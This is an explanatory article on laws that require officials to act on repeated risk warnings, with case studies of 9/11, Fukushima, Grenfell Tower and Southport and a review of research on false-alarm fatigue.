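# Laws that require officials to respond to repeated risk warnings

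## What is a statutory response trigger?

A statutory response trigger is a legal rule that requires a named official to take a specified action by a set deadline once a specified event occurs. The event may be a single warning of danger, a set number of warnings within a set period (a count trigger), or a measurement that crosses a fixed limit, such as a fall in a bank's capital (a measured trigger). Legislatures write such rules for hazards that are often noticed first by people outside the responsible office, such as engineers, accident investigators, scientists, employees and neighbours.

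Most safety law instead gives officials powers and leaves them to judge whether a warning calls for using them. This is usually sensible, because an office that had to investigate every letter would have little time for other work. But it is a weakness when warnings repeat, because an official can set each one aside for a decent reason and no rule requires anyone to consider them together. Inquiries into the warnings that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this criticism.

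Whether a statute requires officials to act or only allows them to often depends on one verb. Ordinarily, "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reverence for the Law, and Statutory Interpretation* lists this among the rules the US Supreme Court uses to read statutes. American courts mostly follow the word the legislature chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 report for members of Congress, describes a suit over river herring and shad that the plaintiffs believed were overfished off the mid-Atlantic coast. Under the statute, the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a management plan if the regional council fails to submit one in time, so the appeals court held that the Secretary had no duty that a court could enforce.

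There are exceptions. In a case about lead dust in homes, another appeals court found a continuing duty to update safety standards, even though the provision read "may be amended from time to time as necessary". The court reasoned that Congress had made clear it wanted lead hazards eliminated as fast as possible. Advocacy groups had to sue to establish this duty, after eight years of inaction.

### Rules that resemble a response trigger

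A statutory response trigger requires an official to act after someone warns them of a risk. It differs from a duty to warn the public, such as the one the Australian state of Victoria created after the bushfires of 7 February 2009. A royal commission found that no person or authority in the state had formal responsibility for issuing bushfire warnings at the time. Under an Act of 2010, the new Fire Services Commissioner "must issue warnings" to protect life and property. Eburn observed in *The emerging legal issue of failure to warn* (2012) that this was not a duty to take steps to prevent the harm. A commissioner who told every household about a fire and did nothing more would have complied with that section. It is also unclear whether a resident who received no warning could claim damages. Justice Connect, in its memo for lawyers *Do government bodies and public authorities have a duty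 to warn* (2023), was not aware of any court that had considered Victoria's provisions.

A reporting duty falls on a company. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 places one on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which the bill defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office "shall review" the developers' reports, but this section of the bill sets no deadline for the review and requires no finding on any report.

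Some laws give officials a power but don't require them to use it. Section 16 of the UK's *Reservoirs Act 1975*, as originally enacted, applies when a reservoir appears to the enforcement authority to be unsafe and to need immediate action to protect people or property. Even then, the authority "may take" such measures as it considers proper. HSE's *Reservoirs and HSW act*, inspection guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a similar power to carry out neglected repairs and charge the operator. Both powers are strong, but neither has a date by which anyone must decide whether to use it.

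### The seven elements

Anyone drafting a response trigger has seven things to settle, and a gap in one can undo the other six.

A statutory response trigger first has to define who may give a warning. A short list, such as licensed engineers and an accident investigation board, limits the number of warnings and improves their quality, but it excludes a neighbour who saw a crack. California's law is a compromise, under which the office "shall" review what developers send and "may" review what members of the public send.

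A statute might define a warning as a phone call, a completed form or a signed report with evidence attached. If it leaves the term undefined, an official can treat an alarming letter as ordinary correspondence, and the deadline for responding never starts.

The threshold is the level of seriousness or evidence, or the number of warnings, at which the duty begins. A false alarm is a warning or trigger that fires when there is no danger. A miss is a real danger for which no warning or trigger fired. With the same information, lowering the threshold will reduce misses but produce more false alarms, so the choice depends on which error does more harm.

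The response clock is the time the law allows between the trigger and the required act. Its starting point matters as much as its length, because an official can delay a clock that starts only when they accept the warning as valid. If the law sets no fixed period, US agencies need only act within a "reasonable time". The Congressional Research Service cites a survey of cases in which courts usually drew the line between reasonable and unreasonable delay at several years.

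Setting a fixed date often fails to make agencies act on time. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Several of the studies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed found that agencies miss such deadlines much more often than they meet them, and that a deadline speeds up the average rule by only a few months. Most of this evidence is about writing regulations, which takes a year or two even when it goes well. Answering a letter takes less work, so officials may well meet those deadlines more often.

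The fifth element, the required act, is the central part of the rule and has its own section below. The sixth is publication. An answer can go to the person who gave the warning, to the legislature or to everyone. If it goes to nobody, an outsider cannot tell whether officials considered the warning and rejected it or simply lost it. From January 2027, California's office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will show that reviews took place, but not what the office concluded about any particular warning.

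The last element of a trigger is the consequence of failing to respond, and often there is none. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gave regulators nine months to write rules on incentive pay at financial firms, but according to Lipton's *Statutory Hammers* (2026), they have never finalised any. A legislature can instead specify a default outcome that takes effect automatically if the official does nothing by the deadline. American lawyers call this a hammer. Under 1984 amendments to federal waste law, certain disposal methods became illegal if the environmental regulator had not issued rules for them in time. Dodd-Frank also included a hammer, but for mortgages. Strict lending standards would take effect unless the new consumer finance bureau issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. The bureau issued them, the industry supplied data and argued over details,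 and according to Lipton no lawsuits followed.

Lipton advocates hammers, and the mortgage case is a favourable example because bad mortgages had just helped cause a financial crisis, so the bureau might have acted quickly anyway. The Congressional Research Service agrees that hammers make agencies act, but it also describes a case study in which the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions. Sylvester (2024) opposes hammers and prefers that courts enforce ordinary deadlines.

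### From acknowledging to acting

A statutory response trigger can require an official to do any of five things. From least to most demanding, these are to acknowledge the warning, explain the official's position on it, review the danger, decide what to do, and act.

A response duty is an obligation to reply to a warning, either by acknowledging it or by explaining a decision. Acknowledging means confirming receipt, which an automatic e-mail can do. Explaining means giving reasons, usually in writing, so somebody must at least read the warning first. A review duty goes further and requires the official to examine the danger itself and record a finding. This generally means new measurements, a second expert or a visit, whereas an official can meet a response duty from a desk, using last year's file.

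Even so, a duty to review does not necessarily include a duty to decide. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the US Department of the Interior reform the way it applied environmental law to offshore drilling. The department opened a review of its procedures in October 2011 and then took no further action. An environmental group sued to force a final decision. The governing text said that agencies "shall continue to review" their procedures, which made review mandatory but set no end point. The court held that this duty did not plainly include a duty to complete the review.

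The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the federal oversight of frontier AI, requires a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds that determine which developers and models the law covers. At least once every two years, the official must review them, "determine whether an increase is warranted", and publish the determination and its basis. But this duty follows a schedule, and no warning can require the official to act sooner.

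A decision does not guarantee action. An official may conclude that a danger is real and order repairs that nobody has the money for, or may lawfully decide to do nothing. A rule can also require one of the five acts without requiring the others. If it requires an inspection but no reply, the person who gave the warning may not know that anyone listened.

Courts have limited power to enforce these steps. In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body made a decision lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that the judge does not substitute a view of the correct decision, and that the body may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Similarly, when an American agency delays, courts can order it to act but cannot dictate what it does. A legislature that wants a particular outcome therefore has to write that outcome into the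 statute.

### One dam, three wordings

The wording of a statutory response trigger matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A dam inspector writes three times in one year to the official in charge of dam safety. On 1 February she reports a damp patch at the foot of an earth embankment. On 1 June she reports that the patch has become a steady trickle. On 1 October she reports that the trickle is cloudy, a sign that the water is carrying soil from inside the dam.

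Suppose first that the statute says the official "may consider" an inspector's warning. The official then has no duty to act and can file all three letters unread. A conscientious official would visit the dam by October at the latest, but the statute would not require it. If the dam fails, an inquiry may criticise the official's judgment but will find no breach of this rule.

Now suppose that the official "shall reply within 60 days with reasons". Replies fall due on 2 April, 31 July and 30 November. In the first, the official writes that damp patches are common on earth dams and that the last full inspection found this one sound. In the second, the official writes that the flow is within the range seen at similar dams, and in the third, that staff will take a look in the spring. All three replies arrive on time and contain reasons, so they meet the duty even though the official has reviewed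 nothing. They also create a dated record of what the official knew, which the inspector can take to a legislator or a newspaper. If a reply fails to come, she may be able to ask a court to order one, but the court won't decide whether the dam is safe. US appeals courts differ on whether a judge must order the overdue reply or may first weigh the official's other work.

The strictest wording is that the official "shall inspect and publish a finding within 60 days, failing which the reservoir is lowered". Someone must visit the dam and the official must publish a conclusion by 2 April, or the reservoir is lowered. An official who wants to keep it full therefore has to carry out the inspection, and an unfinished review does not satisfy the duty. The finding may still be poor. One line declaring the embankment free of immediate danger would prevent the lowering, and the main protection against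 such a line is that other engineers can read it. The clause also doesn't specify who opens the valves or at what level to stop. If the damp patch was only spring rain, and the official's staff missed the deadline because they were busy elsewhere, a town loses part of its water supply to a false alarm.

None of these wordings depends on the number of warnings. Under the duty to reply, each letter has its own deadline, and nobody has to compare October's letter with February's. Under the duty to inspect, one letter is enough, so the official must visit the site for every damp patch that any inspector reports. A count trigger would require replies to the first two warnings and an inspection after the third, much as victims of anti-social behaviour in England and Wales can demand a review after three complaints. That would spare the official many wasted journeys, but at this dam it would also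 delay the first compulsory inspection until some time between 1 October and 30 November, when the water was already running cloudy.

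## What happened when repeated warnings led to no formal review?

Inquiries into disasters often find that someone had warned the responsible office more than once. The records of four disasters contain enough names and dates to work out what a statutory trigger would have done. The disasters are the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States, the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the fire at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, and the murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, in 2024.

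The method is to take the warnings in the order they arrived, suppose that a trigger had been in force, and calculate the date on which it would have required a review. This is mostly arithmetic. It is much harder to judge whether the review would have found the danger, since it could have started on time and examined the wrong thing, and whether anyone could have removed the danger in the time left.

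### The United States before 11 September 2001

In 2001 the CIA briefed President George W. Bush through the President's Daily Brief, a bulletin of six to eight short articles that only a handful of officials saw. Between his inauguration and 10 September, more than 40 of these articles concerned Osama bin Laden, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, the chapter on that year's warnings in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report.

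Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, also sent warnings to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. On 23 March he told her he thought there were al Qaeda cells in the United States. On 29 May he wrote that attacks were likely and that afterwards "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them". On 28 June he wrote that six weeks of signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo" and that he expected a major attack in July.

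The Daily Brief of 6 August carried an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and some 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had understood the article to be historical and was heartened by the number of investigations. Neither the National Security Council nor Clarke's interagency group met to discuss it. The Commission found no indication that the president and his top advisers discussed a domestic attack again before 11 September.

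No law required officials to respond to the warnings. The Daily Brief informs the president, who decides how to respond. That summer, officials did much more about threats abroad than at home. They closed the embassy in Yemen, raised the alert for troops in six countries to its highest level and launched operations against al Qaeda cells with the help of some 20 countries. In the United States, Clarke called the domestic agencies together on 5 July, but nobody asked them how they planned to respond. An immigration official asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never received one. The Federal Aviation Administration could order airlines to adopt new security measures, but none of the directives it issued that summer increased security at checkpoints or on board aircraft.

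A rule requiring a review after a set number of warnings would have taken effect early and repeatedly. The thirty-six items by 6 August averaged about one every six days, so a threshold of ten warnings about the same group in three months would probably have forced a review by the spring. But most of the reports concerned threats overseas, and a review would most likely have focused there, where officials were already busy.

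A trigger set off by any warning of an attack inside the United States would have been better targeted. It would have been set off in mid-May, when an anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack in the country with high explosives. Clarke's group put that report at the top of its agenda the next day, but nobody could corroborate it. The trigger would have been set off again on 6 August. Officials would then have had to make a finding by 5 September under a 30-day deadline, or by 5 October under the 60-day deadline in the dam example.

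The earlier date might have mattered because on 22 August two junior officials, both FBI analysts, found out that Khalid al Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July. He was a known associate of al Qaeda and became one of the hijackers. One of the analysts drafted a request for the New York office to search for him. She wanted the agents to start as soon as possible, but when she sent the request on 28 August she marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days, until 27 September.

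If the White House had held a review and asked the FBI for everything it had on al Qaeda members in the country, Mihdhar's name might well have come up and the search for him might have become a priority. Agents would then have had a week or two to find him and learn what he was planning, with a real though small chance of success. The 9/11 Commission found that the summer's threat reports contained few specifics about time, place, method or target, and it could not say for certain that they related to the September plot.

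Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies and gave a statutory basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts combine foreign and domestic reports. These changes addressed a gap the Commission had described, in which the agencies responsible for foreign intelligence watched for threats abroad, the domestic agencies waited for evidence of cells at home, and nobody looked for a foreign threat to a domestic target. The main reforms changed who assembles a warning but did not require the president or an adviser to answer it, review it or reach a decision by any date.

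### Fukushima Daiichi

The warnings about Fukushima were few and came years apart. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the plant's first reactor in 1966. Its defences were based on the tsunami that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile and assumed a water level of 3.1 metres, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it, raised some pumps, made buildings watertight and increased the water level the defences could withstand to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres.

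The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued the official warning in July 2002 (the magazine's timeline puts it a year earlier). It concluded in a long-term assessment that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. The civil engineers considered this, but they had no data on past tsunamis from that stretch, so they had no model of where a wave would start.

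In 2008 TEPCO ran preliminary simulations, which suggested that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American policy institute, found that the company did not follow up on the simulations and that it reported them to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), only on 7 March 2011. By then TEPCO was telling NISA that a wave of more than 10 metres could hit a plant designed to withstand 5.7 metres. The earthquake and tsunami struck four days later.

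Japanese law had required very little of either TEPCO or NISA. *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima"), a campaign group's report, quotes a finding that TEPCO's 2002 re-evaluation was voluntary, that NISA did not review it, and that Japan lacked an effective framework for protecting plants from tsunamis throughout their operating lives. NISA also had no clear power to make an existing plant meet a newer standard. A NISA official who took the 2002 assessment seriously could write to the company and try to persuade it.

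A trigger based on the number of warnings would have been useless, because there were only two major warnings in six years. A duty to review any formal hazard assessment from a government body would have applied from July 2002, more than eight years before the disaster. A trigger based on a measurement could also have worked, if the law had set the limit at the wave height the plant was built to withstand. TEPCO's own estimate exceeded that height in 2008, but it was in the company's files, so the law would also have had to require the company to report it. If the review period had started only when NISA learned of the estimate, a 60-day deadline would have fallen on 6 May 2011, after the disaster.

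Opinions differ on whether a review would have prevented the accident. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO had upgraded its design in line with state-of-the-art safety approaches. In June 2022, however, Japan's Supreme Court rejected evacuees' claims for damages from the state. It reasoned that a government order based on the 2002 assessment would probably have led TEPCO to build a sea wall for the wave it then expected, but that the actual tsunami was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway.

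The disagreement is partly about what the review would have ordered. A sea wall may be of little use against a wave higher than it was built for, whereas watertight rooms for the backup power supply might have helped even against a wave that nobody had predicted. The quality of the reviewer matters too. The government's Investigation Committee judged in its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* that both NISA and TEPCO had prepared insufficiently for tsunamis and severe accidents. NISA could easily have reviewed the 2002 assessment on time and found that it needed more study. Even so, a trigger in 2002 would have left time for another attempt in 2008, while a first review in 2008 would have left less than three years for the building work.

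In 2012 Japan's parliament amended the law on nuclear reactors so that new safety standards apply to existing plants as well as new ones, and it gave enforcement to a new regulator. These changes created a legal power to act on an unwelcome finding, which a review before 2011 would have lacked.

### From Lakanal House to Grenfell Tower

The officials in this case met their legal duty to respond. In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. In March 2013 the coroner who had investigated their deaths wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building rules in England. She called Approved Document B, the government's guidance on complying with fire safety regulations, "a most difficult document to use" and asked for clearer guidance, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building.

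The rules on coroners' reports gave Pickles 56 days to reply in writing, and he did reply, as Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower week 71* records. He promised a new version of the document by 2016-17. The All-Party Parliamentary Fire Safety and Rescue Group, an informal group of members of both houses, also wrote to ministers repeatedly in these years to urge a revision. No statute required ministers to answer, but they did. One replied that he had seen nothing to suggest the changes were urgent.

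The department gave the work to a team under Richard Harral, its head of technical policy from January 2014. It had not changed the document by June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower spread up the building's new cladding and killed 72 people. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 67* describes how the public inquiry questioned Harral about the delay. One official's opinion of the coroner's recommendations became a headline in the magazine, *Senior official said government did not need to kiss the backside* of the Lakanal House coroner. The remark was rude but summarized the law fairly, because the department owed the coroner only a reply.

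A stricter duty could have required the department to review the guidance and publish a finding within 60 days, by the end of May 2013. The department could easily have met that deadline by finding that the guidance was confusing and saying that officials would rewrite it, which Pickles had more or less said already. But it had no deadline for finishing the rewrite and faced no consequence if it didn't finish.

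That deadline had to come early enough to affect the building work. Contractors finished re-cladding Grenfell Tower in 2016, so even if the department had published new guidance in 2016-17 as promised, the panels would already have been on the wall, or nearly so. If the law had made combustible cladding unlawful on tall buildings by default when no revised guidance appeared within two years of the coroner's letter, the ban would have taken effect in March 2015, before most of the panels went up. A count trigger tied to the parliamentary group's letters could have reopened the question around 2014, but an official required to answer each letter could still have repeated the same answer.

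The coroner had asked for clearer guidance, but this might have made no difference, because a clearer document could still have allowed the panels or been easy for a contractor to misread. The most direct warnings about cladding came from elsewhere. Apps and Cuffe's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 66* describes government-funded tests on mock walls in 2001, in which panels of the kind later fixed to Grenfell burned fiercely. It also reports evidence that the government was still failing to act on fire safety warnings in the months before the fire. A rule requiring the department to review its guidance after a failed fire test would have applied twelve years before the coroner wrote, and it would have directed officials to the type of panel later used on the tower.

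Parliament later passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a regulator with a duty to keep the safety and standard of buildings under review. That duty has no triggering event or end date, much like the duty to "continue to review" in the Deepwater Horizon case. According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), officials had consulted on further changes to Approved Document B and were to publish recommendations in 2027, fourteen years after the coroner's letter.

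### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife killed three girls and wounded eight other children and two adults at a children's dance class in Southport. Between 2019 and 2021 teachers had referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Specially trained police officers assess each referral and can pass it to a Channel panel, a group of local agencies chaired by someone from the local authority. The panel may offer support, which the person can refuse.

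The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) sets out how the police handled the three referrals.

| Date of referral | What teachers reported | What Prevent officers did | Date closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 | Exclusion from his previous school for carrying a knife; internet searches for school shootings | Visited him and heard his explanation of the searches | 31 January 2020 |
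| 1 February 2021 | Social media posts that worried another pupil | Assessed the text of the referral and sought nothing further | 17 February 2021 |
| 26 April 2021 | A search for "London Bomb" during a lesson; a strong interest in MI5, the IRA and the Israel-Palestine conflict | Assessed the text of the referral and sought nothing further | 10 May 2021 |

On the second and third occasions, the officer acknowledged the earlier referrals but decided the new one on its own contents. The learning review found that officers had kept to their timetables and largely followed policy, but had made the wrong judgments and should have sent the case to Channel. The number of earlier referrals had no legal effect under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, which said that the police "may" refer a person to a panel, and only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was vulnerable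 to being drawn into terrorism.

Sir Adrian Fulford, who chairs the Southport Inquiry (2026), was harsher. He found that all three referrals should have gone to Channel, given the information the police should have had. (He attributes all three to The Acorns School, but the learning review attributes the second to the attacker's previous school.) He also found that no agency accepted responsibility for the danger the boy posed to other people. Police officers repeatedly considered their work done once they had passed a report to a local safeguarding hub, and they didn't routinely hear what became of it. Social workers moved the case to a voluntary support service, which closed it several times, a pattern Fulford called a merry-go-round.

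In *The Southport Inquiry*, her April 2026 statement to Parliament as Home Secretary, Mahmood said that officials had considered the referrals individually when they should have seen "a cumulative and compounding risk". A count trigger is meant to prevent this, so Southport is the most natural case to test one on. The result depends heavily on the number of warnings required and the time limit. A rule of three warnings within a year would never have fired, because the first and third referrals were almost 17 months apart. A rule of two within a year would have fired on 26 April 2021, since the last two referrals came twelve weeks apart. Two warnings with no time limit would have fired on 1 February 2021. Even that was late in Fulford's view, because the attacker had shown how dangerous he was by 11 December 2019, when he took weapons to his former school intending to kill a pupil.

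The effect of such a law also depends on which warnings count. Police answered five calls to the family's home, and other agencies had records of his violence there. A rule based on reports to any public body would have required a response much sooner than one based only on Prevent referrals. But the body counting the reports would need to see all of them, and the inquiry found that agencies often failed to share them.

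It is unclear whether a Channel panel would have stopped the attack, which took place more than three years after the police closed the third referral. Channel is voluntary, and the attacker's parents often obstructed the agencies that dealt with him. Channel also does not always work. A panel offered Ali Harbi Ali an intervention after his school referred him in 2014, but he murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021.

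A better argument for a review comes from March 2022, when police found the boy on a bus with a knife after he had gone missing from home. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone, and they treated it as a mental health episode. The Southport Inquiry concluded that agencies with even a roughly adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him, and that police would then, in all probability, have searched his home. They would have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison, and terrorist material on his computer. A review in 2021 might therefore have been useful if it had left a written finding that officers could see, even if the panel's support had achieved nothing. But the finding would have had to reach the right officer, and information about this boy often failed to reach the people who needed it.

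*Prevent Learning Review*, by Prevent Watch, a campaign group critical of the programme, disputes the idea that three referrals should together have led to a Channel case. It objects that the learning review took less than a month and relied on documents, with no interviews. These are fair criticisms of the method, but the public inquiry took oral evidence for months and reached the same conclusion about Channel as the learning review.

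The government has since adopted its own count trigger, set at two referrals. Under the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), officers cannot close the case of someone referred more than once without a senior police officer's approval. They must also record any earlier referrals in their assessment. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2025) had already announced guidance to ensure several agencies consider repeat referrals. In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), ministers accept that the police should have assessed the cumulative risk at the second and third referrals.

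These rules are policy and guidance, so a later government could withdraw them without asking Parliament. The required step is also modest, because a senior officer can sign off a file without a review. In February 2021, that officer would have had a short referral, a note of the earlier one and a junior colleague's recommendation to close. The rule will do more good if senior officers routinely ask what their colleagues have checked. Further changes may follow, since the inquiry's second phase, which began on 8 July 2026 (Landmark Chambers, *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins*, 2026), is examining how the state identifies and manages people fixated on violence.

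### Warnings that came to nothing

All four cases are known because a disaster happened, so conclusions drawn from them are subject to selection bias, since the sample depends on the outcome. Governments hold inquiries when people die, not when a warning turns out to be mistaken, so anyone who learns about warnings from inquiries will see very few false alarms. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* has some 180 pages on the government's response to Lakanal House, the department's work from 2013 to 2017 and the warnings about combustible cladding, a level of detail that nobody gives to a coroner's letter when no fire follows.

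Referrals to Prevent give an idea of how many warnings there are for each disaster. The Home Office counts more than 66,000 since 2015. Channel panels considered over 12,850 cases, and more than 5,700 people agreed to receive support. Referrals of children grew from under 3,000 in 2016 to over 4,700 in the latest year, according to the Children's Commissioner for England.

A hypothetical example shows what this means for a trigger. Suppose that teachers and others refer 60,000 people over a decade, and six of them later kill someone. If one referral is enough to require a full review, officials carry out 10,000 reviews for each future killer. Suppose also that 6,000 of those people are referred at least twice, including three of the six killers. If only a second referral requires a review, officials carry out 2,000 reviews for each future killer they review, but they miss the other three.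 And 1,999 of every 2,000 reviews still concern people who don't go on to kill anyone, though some of them may benefit from the attention.

The true figures could be better or worse than these. To estimate them, a researcher would need to know how many people were referred twice and went on to live peacefully, which people investigating a single attack have no reason to find out. After Southport, the Home Office and the police reviewed how officers had handled similar cases in the past, according to Mahmood. Those cases are closer to a fair sample because they include people who have harmed nobody.

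Hindsight bias is a separate problem, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The chair of NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's Fukushima commission, wrote that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". Arrowsmith (2026), reporting from Liverpool Town Hall in *Southport Inquiry*, quoted Fulford saying almost the same of Southport. Both may well be right, but they already knew which pages mattered when they read the files.

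Officials in the summer of 2001 had no such help. On 24 May alone, counterterrorism staff dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous tip about a cell in Canada. They expected an attack on 4 July, but none came. Some at the Defense Department wondered whether al Qaeda was sending false signals to study American reactions. On 27 July Clarke himself reported that the spike in intelligence about an imminent attack had stopped, although he urged colleagues to stay ready. The request to look for Mihdhar stands out now because his name is well known.

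Case selection also hides the successes of officials who used their discretion well. The 9/11 Commission thought that operations against al Qaeda cells in 2001 may have averted attacks on two or three American embassies, and no statute with a deadline had required anyone to launch the operations. Prevented attacks like these get only brief mention in reports on other subjects. The four cases therefore can't show that officials with a duty to review do better, on the whole, than officials who are free to choose. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that an office can receive several serious warnings, handle each one lawfully and on time, and still never examine the danger.

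## Why do officials leave repeated warnings unanswered?

Officials often read a warning, and even reply to it, without doing much about the danger. Historians, political scientists and sociologists have offered several explanations, mostly based on studies of surprise attacks, wars and engineering accidents. It matters to a legislature which is right, because a legal duty to respond would remedy only some of the causes.

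### Missed, dismissed or unwelcome

One explanation is that officials can't pick out the warnings that matter. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's attack on the US fleet in December 1941. She distinguished signals, the reports that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading reports around them. American intelligence had plenty of signals, but they arrived among far more noise and were easy to recognise only after the attack. If she is right, one more warning may not help, because it would arrive among the same noise.

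In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts attributed major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, so a leader who expects peace can read almost any report as innocent. Betts concluded that no reorganisation could prevent such failures.

Leaders may also believe a warning and still do nothing. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examined this gap. The options for responding may be expensive, unpopular or unlikely to work, so an official who accepts that a crisis is coming may still be tempted to wait for better information. *Warning about War*, a later book by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warning as an attempt at persuasion. On this view, even a correct warning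 can fail if the recipient does not trust the person giving it or sees nothing useful to do. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, similarly describes warning as communication that aims to prompt an informed response.

Repetition can even make a danger seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Engineers and managers investigated the damage but, as the shuttles kept returning safely, gradually came to class it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The case is difficult for supporters of review duties because NASA already held formal reviews before each launch,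 and Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed the rules. Another review by the same people, using the same idea of acceptable damage, would probably have reached the same answer.

*Warnings* (2017), by R.P. Eddy and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, studies experts who foresaw disasters and failed to convince anyone. According to Big Think, the book examines the expert, the decision makers, the critics and the predicted event in each case. Officials may dismiss a warning about an event with no precedent because it seems too ridiculous to believe. Fukushima partly fits this explanation, since engineers had no record of a large tsunami starting off that stretch of coast.

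Clarke and Eddy would create a National Warning Office in the White House to look for coming disasters across the whole of government. Reviewers liked the case studies more than the method. NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, objected that the book does not explain how to rank a Cassandra's warning against the threats from hostile states. A blogger at Bayesian Investor made a similar complaint in *Book review* (2018), crediting Clarke and Eddy with choosing good warnings to investigate but doubting that they had explained how. Clarke does offer one test. According to MIT News, he said that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert who has studied the data, and can't be "any old person off the street". That test would limit the number of warnings, but would also exclude the teachers who referred the Southport attacker.

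A warning office might spot dangers that fall between agencies, but officials could still leave its warnings unanswered unless a statute required somebody to respond. Richard Clarke was in much the same position in 2001. He worked in the White House, understood the terrorist threat and could write directly to the national security adviser, but no statute required anybody to answer him.

### Do false alarms wear people out?

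An official who has looked into ten false alarms may not take the eleventh warning seriously. Researchers call this warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect, and they have tested it most thoroughly on Americans who live in areas prone to tornadoes. The US National Weather Service records whether a tornado followed each warning, and in about three-quarters of cases none did.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. It controlled for other differences, such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. However, the study did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

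For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households within weeks of 17 weather events. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although in most areas they made up more than half of all warnings. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have discouraged them from acting, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

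*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States, neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, although 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. These answers are weak evidence because people are poor judges of how they will behave in a storm. The average false-alarm ratio in these counties was also close to 90%, so the surveys provide little evidence about a system whose warnings are usually right.

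False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. People who seem tired of warnings can instead be unable to act on them. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the forecasts and kept reassessing the danger, but many had no safe place to go. Most of the dead had lived in two parks of manufactured homes, neither of which had a storm shelter. Officials can also be unable to act on warnings. Before 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear regulator lacked clear powers over existing plants.

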